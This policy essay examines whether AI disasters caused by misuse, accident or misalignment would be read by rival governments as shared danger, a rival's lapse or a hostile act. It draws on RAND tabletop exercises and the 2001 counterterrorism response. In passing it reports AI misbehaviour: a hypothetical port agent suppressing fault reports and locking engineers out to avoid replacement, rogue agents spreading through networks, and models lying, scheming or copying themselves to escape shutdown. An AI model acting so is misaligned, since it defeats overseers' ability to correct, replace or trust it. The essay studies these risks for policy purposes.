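# Whether misuse, accident or misalignment disasters would read differently to rival governments

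## Three causes of disaster and three ways a rival can read it

An AI disaster is a large harm, such as a mass poisoning, a long blackout or a market collapse, in which an artificial intelligence system plays a material part. People who work on AI policy ask whether such an event in one country would change minds in another. They usually mean the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable systems and whose governments regard each other as rivals. They call an event a "warning shot" if it is bad enough to make a greater danger believable but small enough to leave time to act.

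A terrorist cell with a chatbot, a hospital system with a bug and a model that works against its own operators would give a foreign government different things to fear and different people to blame. Much of the writing on warning shots treats them all as one kind of event. The cause matters because officials abroad have to decide whether the same thing could happen to them. Even if they are sure it could, they may respond with better tests, more spending on defence or by racing harder. They could also call a halt, which means stopping the training of the most capable models in their own country, but that is expensive.

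### Misuse, accident and misalignment

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, whether by terrorists, criminals or agents of a state. For example, four members of a sect might download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify) and alter it so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The model then gives them the advice they ask for on poisoning a reservoir, and they follow it.

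An accident is unintended harm from a deployed system that malfunctions or that people rely on wrongly. Suppose a hospital chain's dosing software starts misplacing a decimal point after an update, and nurses who stopped double-checking it months ago give two hundred patients ten times the right dose.

Misalignment is harm from a model that pursues an aim its developers did not intend. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* lists such models alongside cyberattacks, new bioweapons and unplanned military escalation, but as a more distant risk. Suppose a company trains an agent to run a port and rewards it for every week without a reported fault. The agent learns to suppress the reports. When engineers come to replace it, it locks them out of the controls, and two ships collide in the harbour.

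Real events will often fit two of these descriptions. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), the economist David Tan lists among possible warning shots an optimisation model that cuts power to hospitals to balance the load on a grid. If the engineers forgot to tell the model that hospitals come first, most people would call that an accident. If they did tell it, but training still produced a model that pursued only a balanced load, it is misalignment. Investigators would need the training records to tell the difference, and a foreign government is unlikely to get them. Misuse and misalignment can overlap too. A gang might tell an agent to attack one bank, and the agent might go on to attack forty others that the gang never named.

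The choice of label has political uses. Calling a disaster an accident suggests that a patch will fix it, while calling it misuse suggests that there is a criminal to catch. Misalignment is a more awkward label because it casts doubt on how the company trains its models, and perhaps on how every company does. The government of the country where the disaster happened will prefer one of these labels, and a rival has no particular reason to accept it. Attribution therefore requires convincing others of the cause as well as establishing it. RAND, an American research organisation, built a tabletop exercise (a simulated crisis in which participants play officials and debate what to do) around a single cyberattack with three possible culprits.

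Governments also use the term "loss of control" for AI that acts beyond effective human oversight. The term covers most misalignment disasters and some accidents, so an official who uses it may mean either.

### The three readings and their signs

Officials abroad can see a disaster as a *shared danger* that could also strike their own country. They can see it as the *rival's lapse* and blame the other country's firms, rules or security. Or they can see it as a *hostile act*, suspecting that the other government intended it or is hiding its role. Their private beliefs rarely become public, at least not soon, but there are signs of them in what they say, the rules they then impose at home, and the remedy they propose abroad.

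| Reading | Public statements | Rules at home | Remedy abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared danger | Describe a weakness of the technology and mention the speaker's own systems | New tests or limits that bind domestic developers | Joint testing, incident hotlines, common limits |
| Rival's lapse | Name a foreign firm, regulator or political system | Bans on the rival's products, little that is new for domestic firms | Demands that the rival tighten its rules; advice to third countries to buy elsewhere |
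| Hostile act | Speak of an attack or a cover-up | Security alerts, defensive measures, restrictions on the rival's firms and nationals | Sanctions, retaliation, demands for an outside inquiry |

Domestic rules deserve the most weight of these signs, because a rule that delays a country's own developers sets it back in a race, while a minister can call AI risk a problem for all humanity without giving anything up. But a rule that appears a month after a disaster may have been in draft for two years, and it may serve some other purpose, such as political control of what chatbots write. A government may also test its own models in secret and publish nothing, in which case outsiders won't know that it saw the disaster as a shared danger.

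Proposals made abroad are harder to interpret, because a remedy that treats the danger as shared can look like a trick to the other side. In a September 2026 column carried by Jewish World Review, Catherine Thorbecke argued that Chinese officials take the risks seriously enough but need persuading that "AI safety" is not another name for holding China back. Washington might thus offer common limits because it reads the danger as shared, while Beijing reads the offer as a hostile act.

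A rival can also combine these readings, or change its reading as facts come in. Morse and Pratt (2019), who study how governments defend their reputations after breaking international rules, say that audiences first decide whether the state is responsible for the violation, then form expectations about what it will do next. The accused government tries to influence them at both stages. A government whose company has just caused an AI disaster therefore has a motive to announce that any such model would have done the same, which is also what an honest government would announce if the warning were true.

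A rival government may read an accident as a hostile act even if no one intended harm. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* describes what could follow if an AI-powered military platform failed and did damage in another country. The harmed state might engage the military it identifies as its attacker, or retaliate, and if its response also relied on AI-enabled platforms, those could fail too.

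### Why officials reach for character

Research on international relations gives fair reason to expect that rivals will lean towards blame. In social psychology, the fundamental attribution error, named by Lee Ross of Stanford, is the tendency to explain what others do by their character and underrate their circumstances. The Quincy Institute's *The Geopolitics of Empathy* applies this idea to states that misjudge each other's motives. Nonzero's *Ode to a world-saving idea* describes a refinement that matters more here. When an enemy or rival does something good, people credit circumstances instead of character.

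The political scientist Jonathan Mercer built a theory of reputation on that asymmetry. In *Reputation and international politics*, he tested it on a series of crises before the First World War, against deterrence theory's view that a state earns its reputation by what it does. Maeda Yuji of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) summarizes the argument in NIDS's *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence*. In Mercer's theory, observers attribute another state's unwelcome actions to bad character, but its welcome ones to outside pressure or their own efforts. Mercer concluded that a good reputation among other states is not worth fighting for.

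Mercer's logic is discouraging when applied to AI. A disaster that spills across the border is unwelcome, so officials will look for carelessness or malice behind it. If the rival government then publishes the logs, warns other countries and offers joint tests, officials will welcome those acts but give it little credit for them. They will suppose that journalists already had the story, or that the rival has fallen behind and wants everyone to slow down.

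A generation earlier, Robert Jervis's *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) set out fourteen tendencies, including several of these. Decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are, partly because some officials regard suspicion as their job and partly because suspicion feels like the safe choice. They also tend to see a rival's conduct as more centralised and coordinated than it is. And governments often do not realise when their own actions have departed from the plan and given an unintended impression. Jervis illustrates this last tendency with the quarrel between Washington and Berlin over Samoa in the late 1880s. Agents on the spot behaved provocatively, and each capital assumed that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's behaviour was official policy. A modern equivalent would be foreign officials mistaking a private laboratory's blunder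 for a government operation, which is easy to do when the line between company and state is hard to see from outside.

Jervis also held that people attribute a rival's unwanted behaviour to its motives and overlook the possibility that it is reacting to what they did. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) similarly wrote that when another state does something unexpected and unwanted, leaders usually decide that they misread its motives and seldom that they misread the situation it faced. In an AI race, that situation might be the pressure to release a model before the other country does. An official who blames a rushed release on the rival's recklessness will not readily see that the official's own country added to the pressure.

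The last of the fourteen hypotheses is the most useful for AI disasters. It is that people treat evidence that fits their theory as proof of it, and forget that the same evidence may fit another theory equally well. In 1940 the British and the Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the ships to try to break out into the Atlantic, and the ships' early course fitted both that and the invasion that followed. Likewise, one would expect to see a model abroad misbehave if the rival's engineers were careless, but also if all models trained in this way had the flaw.

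Jervis thought a government could sensibly err towards distrust, even knowingly, if wrongly trusting a rival would do much more harm than wrongly distrusting it. Dale Copeland, as NIDS reports, challenged Mercer's theory by asking how an observer decides who counts as "self" and who as "other", since a state that sees an ally as part of its own team may judge the ally more kindly. The same could apply to people. American and Chinese engineers who read the same papers and work on the same bugs may see each other as colleagues and look for a disaster's technical cause, while their ministers see each other as representatives of rival governments. *Militant Islam and the Futile Fight for Reputation* (2007) uses evidence on how militant Islamists viewed American and Soviet interventions to challenge Mercer's claim that an act the observer welcomes cannot give a state a reputation for weakness.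 Similarly, if a disaster harms only the country where it happens, some officials in a rival country might be pleased by it and still take it as proof of incompetence.

All of this evidence comes from wars and crises, in which somebody usually intended something. Nobody intends a software fault, so applying the theory to one is an extrapolation, though it seems a reasonable one for these two governments. In *The Damocles Delusion*, Pomeroy ran experiments in the United States and China and found that feeling their own state is powerful makes people perceive more threat, because they rely more on gut feeling and prior belief. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Thorbecke, expects that leaders on both sides "will understandably assume the worst" unless they have some view of each other's safety work.

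Asking officials to imagine the other side's position may not correct a misreading. Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, calls such perspective-taking necessary but warns that it can make a conflict worse. American observers tend to project their own way of thinking onto China, and Chinese observers tend to assume they face an adversary.

### How far an official should update

An official can use a standard method to weigh evidence that fits two theories, as an example with illustrative numbers shows. In this example, a model in the rival's country has caused a disaster, and the official wants to know whether the flaw is common to the technology or peculiar to that model. The official starts by giving "common" a 40% chance, which is odds of 40 to 60, or about 0.67.

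The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if the flaw is common than if it is unique to the rival. Multiplying the old odds that the flaw is common by this ratio gives the new odds. The rival's announcement that all such models are at risk might have a ratio of only 1.5, because a government in trouble would like to spread the blame whether or not the announcement is true. The odds would then rise from 0.67 to 1, which is a probability of 50%.

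Now the official's own laboratories try to reproduce the behaviour. Success might have a ratio of 8, which takes the odds to 8 to 1 and the probability to 89%. Failure might have a ratio of 0.25, which takes the odds to 1 to 4 and the probability to 20%, well below the starting point. (These two ratios describe laboratories that would reproduce a common flaw about 77% of the time, and would see something like it about 10% of the time even if the flaw were peculiar to the rival.)

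In this example, almost all the change in the official's estimate comes from results from the official's own laboratories. An official who gives the rival's announcement no weight (a ratio of 1) still reaches 84% after a successful replication. So officials who distrust a rival can still read a disaster as a shared danger, provided they can check the rival's account with people they trust.

Each cause calls for a different check. After misuse, a government can test whether its own country's models would give a terrorist the same help. After an accident, it can check whether domestic hospitals or power companies rely on the same kind of component in the same way. After misalignment, engineers can put their own model in the same situation and watch what it does, which is easy enough if the rival shares the details but very hard if the rival keeps them secret or the behaviour is rare. Such tests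 mostly can't confirm or rule out the hostile-act reading. A laboratory can show that a model is able to break into a network unprompted, but not that nobody in the rival's government told it to.

Officials in groups may fail to follow this arithmetic. In a large experiment on how people judge an adversary's resolve, Joshua Kertzer and co-authors found that groups started with higher estimates than individuals and revised them less when given new information. If the same holds for judgements about safety, a committee could keep its first impression of a disaster even after reading the laboratory report.

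### What people have predicted

Several people have put forward views on which disasters would bring rivals together, though mostly in passing and without the three readings in mind.

The case for treating misuse as a shared threat is that terrorists threaten every state. In 2026 the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing argued that AI could give small groups, or even individuals, biological capabilities that once belonged only to advanced state laboratories, and that neither China nor the United States gains from this. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also puts weapons-related misuse among the few subjects fit for official talks, along with cyber threats and reliability failures. But CISS also warns that the major powers trust each other so little that either could mistake an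 AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. A rival government is always a plausible suspect in a cyberattack, because states do break into each other's networks. It is a much less plausible suspect in an attack with a contagious disease, which would reach its own people.

Others expect a misuse disaster to lead governments to the same wrong conclusion. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for ending the race towards superhuman AI, imagines a terrorist who uses AI to make a devastating bioweapon. AI companies might then say that the danger had always been AI in "the wrong hands", and that they must hurry to build a better AI for defence. On this view, both governments could sincerely accept that they share the danger, and speed up AI development because of it.

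A rival might see a misalignment disaster as a warning about its own models, because rivals train their models in similar ways. Developers do not write a model's aims into it line by line. AIs are "grown and not crafted", as *If Anyone Builds It* puts it, so a flaw that comes from training could appear wherever developers use the same method. Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, expects common ground here. His *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026) treats misaligned systems as a possible threat to humanity as a whole, and so as a reason for joint risk assessment. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* adds that experts in both countries already agree, in general terms, on the countermeasures, including techniques for keeping AI agents to the tasks people set them. CISS has cited the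 July 2026 intrusion by an OpenAI agent into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a reason for the two governments to keep talking.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a short story in which this happens. The world has to shut down every copy of one AI system, governments see the event as an early sign of worse to come, and the United States and China agree on limits. Each still fears that the other will keep racing, and their agreement could be anything from a mild slowdown to a full stop. The paper presents the story as plausible but not as its main forecast.

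The objection to the misalignment argument is that its evidence tends to arrive a little at a time. If Anyone Builds It points out that models have already lied, schemed and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and calls the general response a shrug. The episodes were rare and occurred in contrived set-ups, and the companies had reason to play them down. A rival's officials can also believe that their own engineers are better.

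Some people in the AI-safety field suspect that national-security officials and technical experts would respond to different events. A model that copies its own parameters to an outside server is very alarming to a specialist, since it suggests both skill and an intention to avoid shutdown. An official without that background may see only an odd fault that the company caught and fixed. Officials would take more notice of an AI that designs a new weapon of mass destruction, breaks into critical infrastructure, or suddenly makes one army much stronger. This is a guess by people who know the experts much better than the officials. If they are right, misuse will tend to alarm officials, who have the power to act, while misalignment will tend to alarm experts, who can tell whether the flaw is common. Someone would then need to explain laboratory findings to officials. One suggestion is that intelligence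 analysts should list the warning signs in advance so that officials recognise them.

Daniel Castro, writing in China Daily in November 2025, expected a worldwide backlash whether the cause was a major misuse or a major technical failure. He thought restrictions and duplicate testing in third countries would then slow both American and Chinese companies. That gives both governments a commercial reason to share research on risk, whichever of them suffers the disaster and whatever they privately think of each other.

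Tan doubts that a warning shot of any kind would change much. In Tan's model, two rivals race for a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner, while a catastrophe would strike both, whoever caused it. Each side compares leading with following, and since the catastrophe would harm it equally either way, making the catastrophe look bigger does not alter the choice. A disaster could even speed up the race if one side believes its own systems are safer than its rival's, and officials who read a disaster as the rival's lapse hold a very similar belief. The exception is a disaster severe enough to change what each side gains by racing, for instance by leading governments to impose heavy penalties on anyone who deploys an uncertified system, or to share the winnings. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that second place is worth almost nothing. Tan contrasts the model with a 2025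 RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint can hold once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the players in that paper's model choose before the race begins, while the United States and China are already in it.

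## One simulated cyberattack with three possible culprits

Simulated crises offer a rough test of these predictions, because players who must recommend a response show which facts they would act on. The most relevant is RAND's Robot Insurgency, part of a series about crises on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs held over two months starting in spring 2025. The players recommended very different responses to the same attack, depending on whether they thought China, terrorists or an AI agent acting on its own had caused it.

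### Two turns, one week apart

Each run took two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor, and an expert briefed the group on events. RAND set the game 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

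In turn 1, a cyberattack hits autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power control systems across the United States. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world, but the American government can't identify who is behind them. The players discuss likely culprits, military options against suspected states, and whether to shut down digital systems in case AI agents are spreading through them.

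In Turn 2, a week later in the game, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take control of factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals. Governments would call this a loss of control. The cause is probably misalignment, but it could also be a badly written instruction.

### A different part for China each time

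In all four runs the players debated who had done it, and whether China was involved. Each answer led them to a different policy.

| Suspected culprit | Response the players wanted | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | An assertive response to an act of war, meant to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | A broad international coalition | Desirable member |
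| A rogue AI agent | Rapid cooperation to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading | Vital partner |

The players thought these responses were mutually exclusive. They said it would be very difficult to mobilise quickly against China in the Taiwan Strait or the South China Sea while also seeking its close cooperation against an AI agent. To lock down networks together, two governments have to tell each other which systems are infected, which also shows a possible enemy which systems are weak. Chinese commanders would also see American ships moving well before anyone in Beijing could check an American explanation.

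The conflict may be less absolute than the players believed. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington put its forces on alert and negotiated privately with Moscow at the same time. But both sides agreed that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba. In RAND's scenario, the governments involved would have to agree on what had happened before they could respond.

The terrorist and rogue-AI responses are much easier to reconcile, since both need China's help. An official who mistook one for the other would lose time and perhaps ask for the wrong kind of help, but would not have threatened a partner. The players' attitude to China therefore depended more on whether the Chinese state was behind the attack than on whether a human or a machine had chosen the targets.

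The list of culprits does not include an ordinary accident, but the players asked for ways to tell whether an AI agent had attacked by accident or on purpose and to trace its origin or owner. Both would matter if a Chinese company's agent did the damage and nobody in China intended it. Smith and colleagues do not report which response the players would have chosen in that case. American officials would then be most tempted to blame a rival's carelessness, or to doubt that the attack was an accident.

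### The cost of a wrong guess

If the players had blamed China in turn 1 and the president had followed their advice, the United States would have spent the week moving forces towards Taiwan while the agents spread into factories. It would then have had to ask for help from the government it had just accused of an act of war. Blaming a rogue AI for a Chinese attack would also have been dangerous, because American officials would have shared details of their networks with the attacker and left Taiwan exposed.

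A simple rule for deciding whether to mobilise compares the expected harm from each possible mistake. Let *p* be the probability that China did it, *A* the harm from failing to mobilise if it did, and *B* the harm from mobilising if it did not. Mobilising has the lower expected harm when *pA* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which is when *p* is greater than *B*/(*A* + *B*). With illustrative values of 10 for *A* and 5 for *B*, the threshold is 5/15, or one in three. An official who follows this rule and sees a 40% chance that China did it would mobilise, despite thinking China is probably innocent.

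If the official knew that a rogue agent was about to overrun the world's factories, *B* might be 20 instead of 5, and the threshold would rise to two in three. In turn 1 the players had little reason to set *B* that high. They knew of 26 deaths and many disruptions, but they didn't learn how far the agents could spread until turn 2. Officials who have never taken a loss of control seriously will also set *B* low, so they will be quicker to act against a rival than their colleagues, even if they are no more suspicious of it.

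Fear of a second attack has a similar effect. Players in every run wanted to know what might come next, and said that not knowing would make them more likely to respond aggressively and to take disruptive preventive steps.

The players also looked for "no-regret" steps, which they would take whoever was to blame. These included strengthening cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military assets such as command and communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. The United States could do all of this without China's help. However, officials in Beijing might see the steps as threatening, because a government preparing for war would also protect its military communications first.

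Players in every run suggested investing in better attribution, which would help confirm or rule out suspicions about the culprit. They doubted that the government could do this alone. Much of the expertise is in AI companies, and the evidence is on networks whose owners would have to hand it over. Attribution also took time in a real case, when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

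### What the players wanted once they knew

After the briefing in turn 2, players in all four runs called international cooperation vital, including with China. They wanted to open a back channel to Beijing on rogue AI before any crisis, so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat. The nearest real equivalent is an AI incident line. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recounts that American officials announced plans for one ahead of the September 2026 summit in Washington. Players in one of RAND's runs wanted a secure means of communication that did not depend on ordinary networks, because they thought an AI agent of this kind would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications.

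The players accepted that the danger was shared, but they still did not trust China. They were very concerned that China or another state would exploit the crisis, and they asked for ways to deter this while the United States dealt with the attack. The same officials would therefore be asking Beijing for help while warning it not to take advantage of the crisis.

Players in every run wanted to counterattack the agents, with ideas ranging from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over an area. If the infected data centre were in China, its government might struggle to tell such an attack from an act of war.

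In every run, at least some players argued that defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks would probably need AI too, and they wanted plans to develop and deploy it rapidly. The players did not call for less AI, and the capabilities and plans that Smith and colleagues list do not include a halt to training new models. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicted the same reaction to a terrorist's bioweapon. Players in RAND's game reacted this way even after a loss of control, which might seem to make the best case for stopping.

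### How much four runs can show

RAND did not design the runs as an experiment, and every group heard first about an attack with no known culprit and then about rogue agents. To measure how much the culprit matters, researchers would need to randomly assign groups to hear that China, terrorists or an AI was responsible, then compare their recommendations. RAND's players instead reasoned aloud about what they would do in each case, and people can be wrong about that. Notetakers recorded what the players said and sometimes what the discussion implied, and RAND analysts then picked out the judgements that the recommendations depended on. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs. They report no votes, so it is unclear how many players favoured each response.

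RAND counted 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former American officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the officials played in the fourth run, which had no analysts. The other six and all the analysts played in the first three. Players in every run wanted better attribution, so this finding does not depend on the analysts.

The officials were not typical of their governments, though. RAND first invited people whose offices had dealt significantly with AI policy, then added others who worked in national-security agencies, had shown an interest in AI, or were recommended by experts or earlier invitees. Such officials may find a rogue AI more believable than a minister who has never thought about one would.

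RAND also wrote the scenario so that the players would eventually face a loss of control, and then told them that this was the cause. Real officials might hear this from one intelligence agency that was fairly confident, while another disagreed. Some would still suspect China. The exercise is therefore good evidence that American officials would care a great deal about who was responsible, but weaker evidence that they would turn to China for help while they could still doubt the answer.

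Rich Girven, writing for RAND's geopolitics-of-AGI group after 52 runs of nine scenarios, describes the goal of the series as "not prediction but preparedness". Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* that recommendations in a separate scenario, about an AI-designed virus, also depended on the players' judgements about a few key issues. RAND may rerun Robot Insurgency with players who can attribute the attack quickly, which would help show whether they cooperate sooner when they have less time to suspect China.

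### The same attack watched from Beijing

All 50 players took American roles, and the attack killed people in their own country. A rival government, such as China's, would face a different problem in responding to the same 26 deaths in Los Angeles.

These officials have one suspect fewer because they can ask their own security services whether China did it, although a hacking unit that acted without orders might not admit it. Washington can't rely on their denial. But they also have another suspect, the American government, which players in American roles had little reason to consider. It might have lost control of its own cyberweapon or be using the attack as a pretext.

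Chinese officials might worry most urgently about how Washington will react. If American forces move towards Taiwan in the first week, the officials have to judge that move before they know much about the AI. When Washington then blames rogue agents and asks for help, it will have just threatened them. They might therefore see the American response as hostile even if they didn't see the disaster that way. In Jervis's Samoa example, each capital took the other side's conduct for official policy, which suggests how easily this could happen.

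Cooperation would also be less urgent if the attack were far away. In RAND's scenario, the agents attack the whole world, so China would have infected systems of its own. Its engineers could examine the agents themselves instead of relying on an American account, and its leaders would need a joint lockdown as much as Washington did. If an American company's agents had attacked only Los Angeles, China's leaders could have blamed the company, tightened the rules on foreign software and waited. RAND's players had no company to blame, because Smith and colleagues name no developer or country of origin for the agents. The worldwide attack and the unnamed developer both make the shared danger easier to see than it would be after many real disasters.

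Security experts from the two countries have warned that either government could misjudge the other. AsiaOne's *US, China security experps propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports their concern that AI might disrupt nuclear command networks or start a military cyberattack. Leaders might then have only minutes to judge whether the other government was responsible. RAND's players, by contrast, had a week of game time before they learned the answer.

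Two other American exercises did include a Chinese side. In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, ran one at a symposium in Washington. It began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, then added signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough to AGI. Participants played American agencies and foreign actors, including China. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes how the teams struggled to verify intelligence and choose a proportionate response, but not what the players representing China decided. People who play China at a Washington symposium may in any case reproduce American ideas about China.

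*Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, describes a July 2026 exercise that used software for the Chinese role instead. Members of two House of Representatives committees played the US government against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The scenario began in the summer of 2027 with a Chinese quarantine of Taiwan and signs of a coming cyberattack. Such an agent may be useful for rehearsing an attack China has planned, but it is a poor guide to how Chinese leaders would react to a disaster they did not cause, because its training material is about what China does to others.

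### When the shock is a Chinese capability

RAND's Cyber Surprise exercises, run six times and published in March 2026, start from a new Chinese capability instead of a disaster. This removes the question of who was responsible. It also removes much of the reason to cooperate, because a new capability mainly shows that a technology can help the country that uses it, not that it can hurt that country as a disaster would. Officials may still conclude that they are in danger, but from the rival, so the natural response is to defend against it and catch up.

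Two Moonshots, another of RAND's scenarios, fits this pattern. China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, while an American company says it already has AGI and asks Washington for immediate support. Girven lists four needs that emerged across six runs: credible technical verification, ways of working with the leading AI laboratories, rapid analysis of AI threats and the ability to act quickly. Cooperation with China is not on the list, though it appeared in every run of Robot Insurgency. The scenarios differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but this does suggest that American players turned to China because of a danger that neither country controlled.

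### European officials and a model that criminals misuse

RAND Europe worked with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, to run exercises for governments outside the US–China contest. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, fifteen to twenty senior officials played members of their country's cabinet, so officials made up a much higher share of participants than in Robot Insurgency.

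The crisis begins with misuse, as criminals exploit FlowGPT, a fictional advanced model, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. The officials' own government has publicly backed and funded the developer, so acting against the company means admitting a failure and harming a strategic asset. The government also has no reliable way to evaluate the model and depends on the developer's voluntary risk assessments, which may be biased.

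A foreign government would have even less evidence. It would see attacks carried out with a model that another state had paid for, and its only account of what happened would come from that state or its favoured company. Criminals rob people in every country, so their involvement should make the shared danger easy to recognise, but the state funding would make it easier to suspect that the criminals were a cover.

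The second turn introduces an equally capable open-weight competitor with few safeguards. In the first turn, officials could press FlowGPT's developer to restrict access or improve its safeguards. They lose that leverage with the competitor because anyone who has downloaded it can keep running it.

The change Shamir and colleagues report is that the officials found the problem harder to manage, because the competitor was harder to monitor and fit with safeguards. But the officials still faced criminals with a powerful tool, and nothing in the second turn suggested that the model had aims of its own. Most of their priorities were for defence at home, such as thresholds for declaring a national crisis, reviews of cyberdefences and independent technical capacity to evaluate AI. They also wanted international frameworks that could start working quickly, because the models and risks crossed borders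 and negotiations during the crisis were too slow.

An open-weight model should make a shared danger easier to prove. A rival government can download and test the model itself, so it has much less need to trust a foreign developer's account. It also knows that criminals in its own country can download the model.

Even so, the European officials had to consider whether to keep intelligence about the threat within a small group of trusted countries or share it widely, including with potential adversaries. RAND's American players had wanted China in a coalition against terrorists, at least in principle. In practice, including China would mean deciding how much intelligence to share with it, and a warning detailed enough to help another country defend itself may also help it attack.

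## Terrorist misuse: the attacks of 2001 and exercises with an AI-designed virus

Governments had to decide how far to help a rival against terrorists long before AI misuse became a concern for them. On 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda hijackers flew three airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, and a fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. The attacks are the clearest modern case of rival governments treating a disaster in one country as a danger to their own. They also resemble AI misuse, because the hijackers used a civilian technology as a weapon while the technology itself worked as its makers intended.

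### Russia and China in the autumn of 2001

Neither China nor Russia was on good terms with Washington in 2001. In April an American surveillance plane had collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot, and China held the American crew for eleven days. Russia was trying to stop the United States from abandoning a treaty that limited missile defences.

Yet on 24 September President Vladimir Putin offered help in a live televised speech. He promised to supply "all the information we have" about where terrorists were and where they trained (RFE/RL, 2001). Russia would also open its airspace to humanitarian flights, join search and rescue operations if necessary, and send arms to the Afghan forces fighting the Taliban, who sheltered al-Qaeda. Putin also said that Central Asian countries might open their airfields, according to VOA, the American state broadcaster.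 That was probably the hardest offer for Moscow to make, because it could bring American forces into former Soviet republics.

China's help was more modest. President Jiang Zemin condemned the attacks the day they happened. According to Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, China's foreign minister arrived in Washington a week later, and Beijing then sent counterterrorism experts to share intelligence. On 19 October Jiang and President George W. Bush met for the first time, in Shanghai. PBS (2001) quoted Bush as saying they had "a common understanding of the magnitude of the threat". Jiang promised cooperation but wanted any military action to have clear targets and spare the innocent.

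Russia and China already believed that they faced the same kind of enemy as the United States. Russia was at war with separatists in Chechnya. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Counterterrorism Cooperation* (2007) explains that China saw itself as a victim of attacks in the 1990s, which it attributed to Uighur separatists in Xinjiang, some of whom had reportedly trained in Afghanistan. Their officials therefore had evidence of the danger from home and did not need to trust an American account of it. They also had no reason to suspect that Washington had staged the 2001 attacks or was hiding its part in them. A hostile government could have emphasized the poor airport security in the United States, but it was hard to blame the victims more than the hijackers.

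Not everyone saw Putin's help as evidence of Russia's good character. The Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Offers Limited Assistance to U.S.-Led Antiterrorism Coalition* suggested that he might be offering more help in exchange for fewer Western complaints about Chechnya. Mercer's theory would predict that people explain a rival's welcome act in this way.

### What the Security Council required

The most lasting result was a set of legal duties. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1373 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to bind every member state. Russia and China could have vetoed the resolution, but both voted for it.

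The Security Council's *Resolution 1373 (2001)* required all states to prevent and suppress the financing of terrorism and to criminalize providing or collecting money for it. AMLU's *Resolution 1373 (2001) Concerning Counter-Terrorism*, a summary by Jordan's anti-money-laundering unit, adds that states had to freeze the funds of people involved in terrorism without delay, deny them safe haven, share information, and cooperate in investigations and extraditions. The Council also set up a committee to monitor compliance and, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001), asked every state to report within 90 days.

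By the signs set out earlier, this is good evidence that governments saw a shared danger. The rules applied to their own banks and courts, and they took effect everywhere, including in countries that al-Qaeda had never attacked. The great powers could also follow the rules, such as freezing terrorists' bank accounts, without weakening themselves against rivals.

Resolution 1540 extended the approach to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in April 2004, a few months after the world learned that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had run a network selling nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The resolution barred states from helping non-state actors obtain such weapons or the means to deliver them. States also had to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to obtain them, account for and guard dangerous materials, and police their borders and exports. These are access controls,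 which keep dangerous things away from people who should not have them while letting others make or use them.

### What the common cause left out

Resolution 1540 defined a non-state actor as a person or organisation acting without a state's lawful authority. It left states' rights and duties under the existing treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons unchanged. The five permanent members of the Security Council could therefore keep their nuclear arsenals while requiring all states to keep such weapons from terrorists. The prospect of a terrorist with a nuclear bomb frightened them, but it gave them no reason to think their own bombs were less useful.

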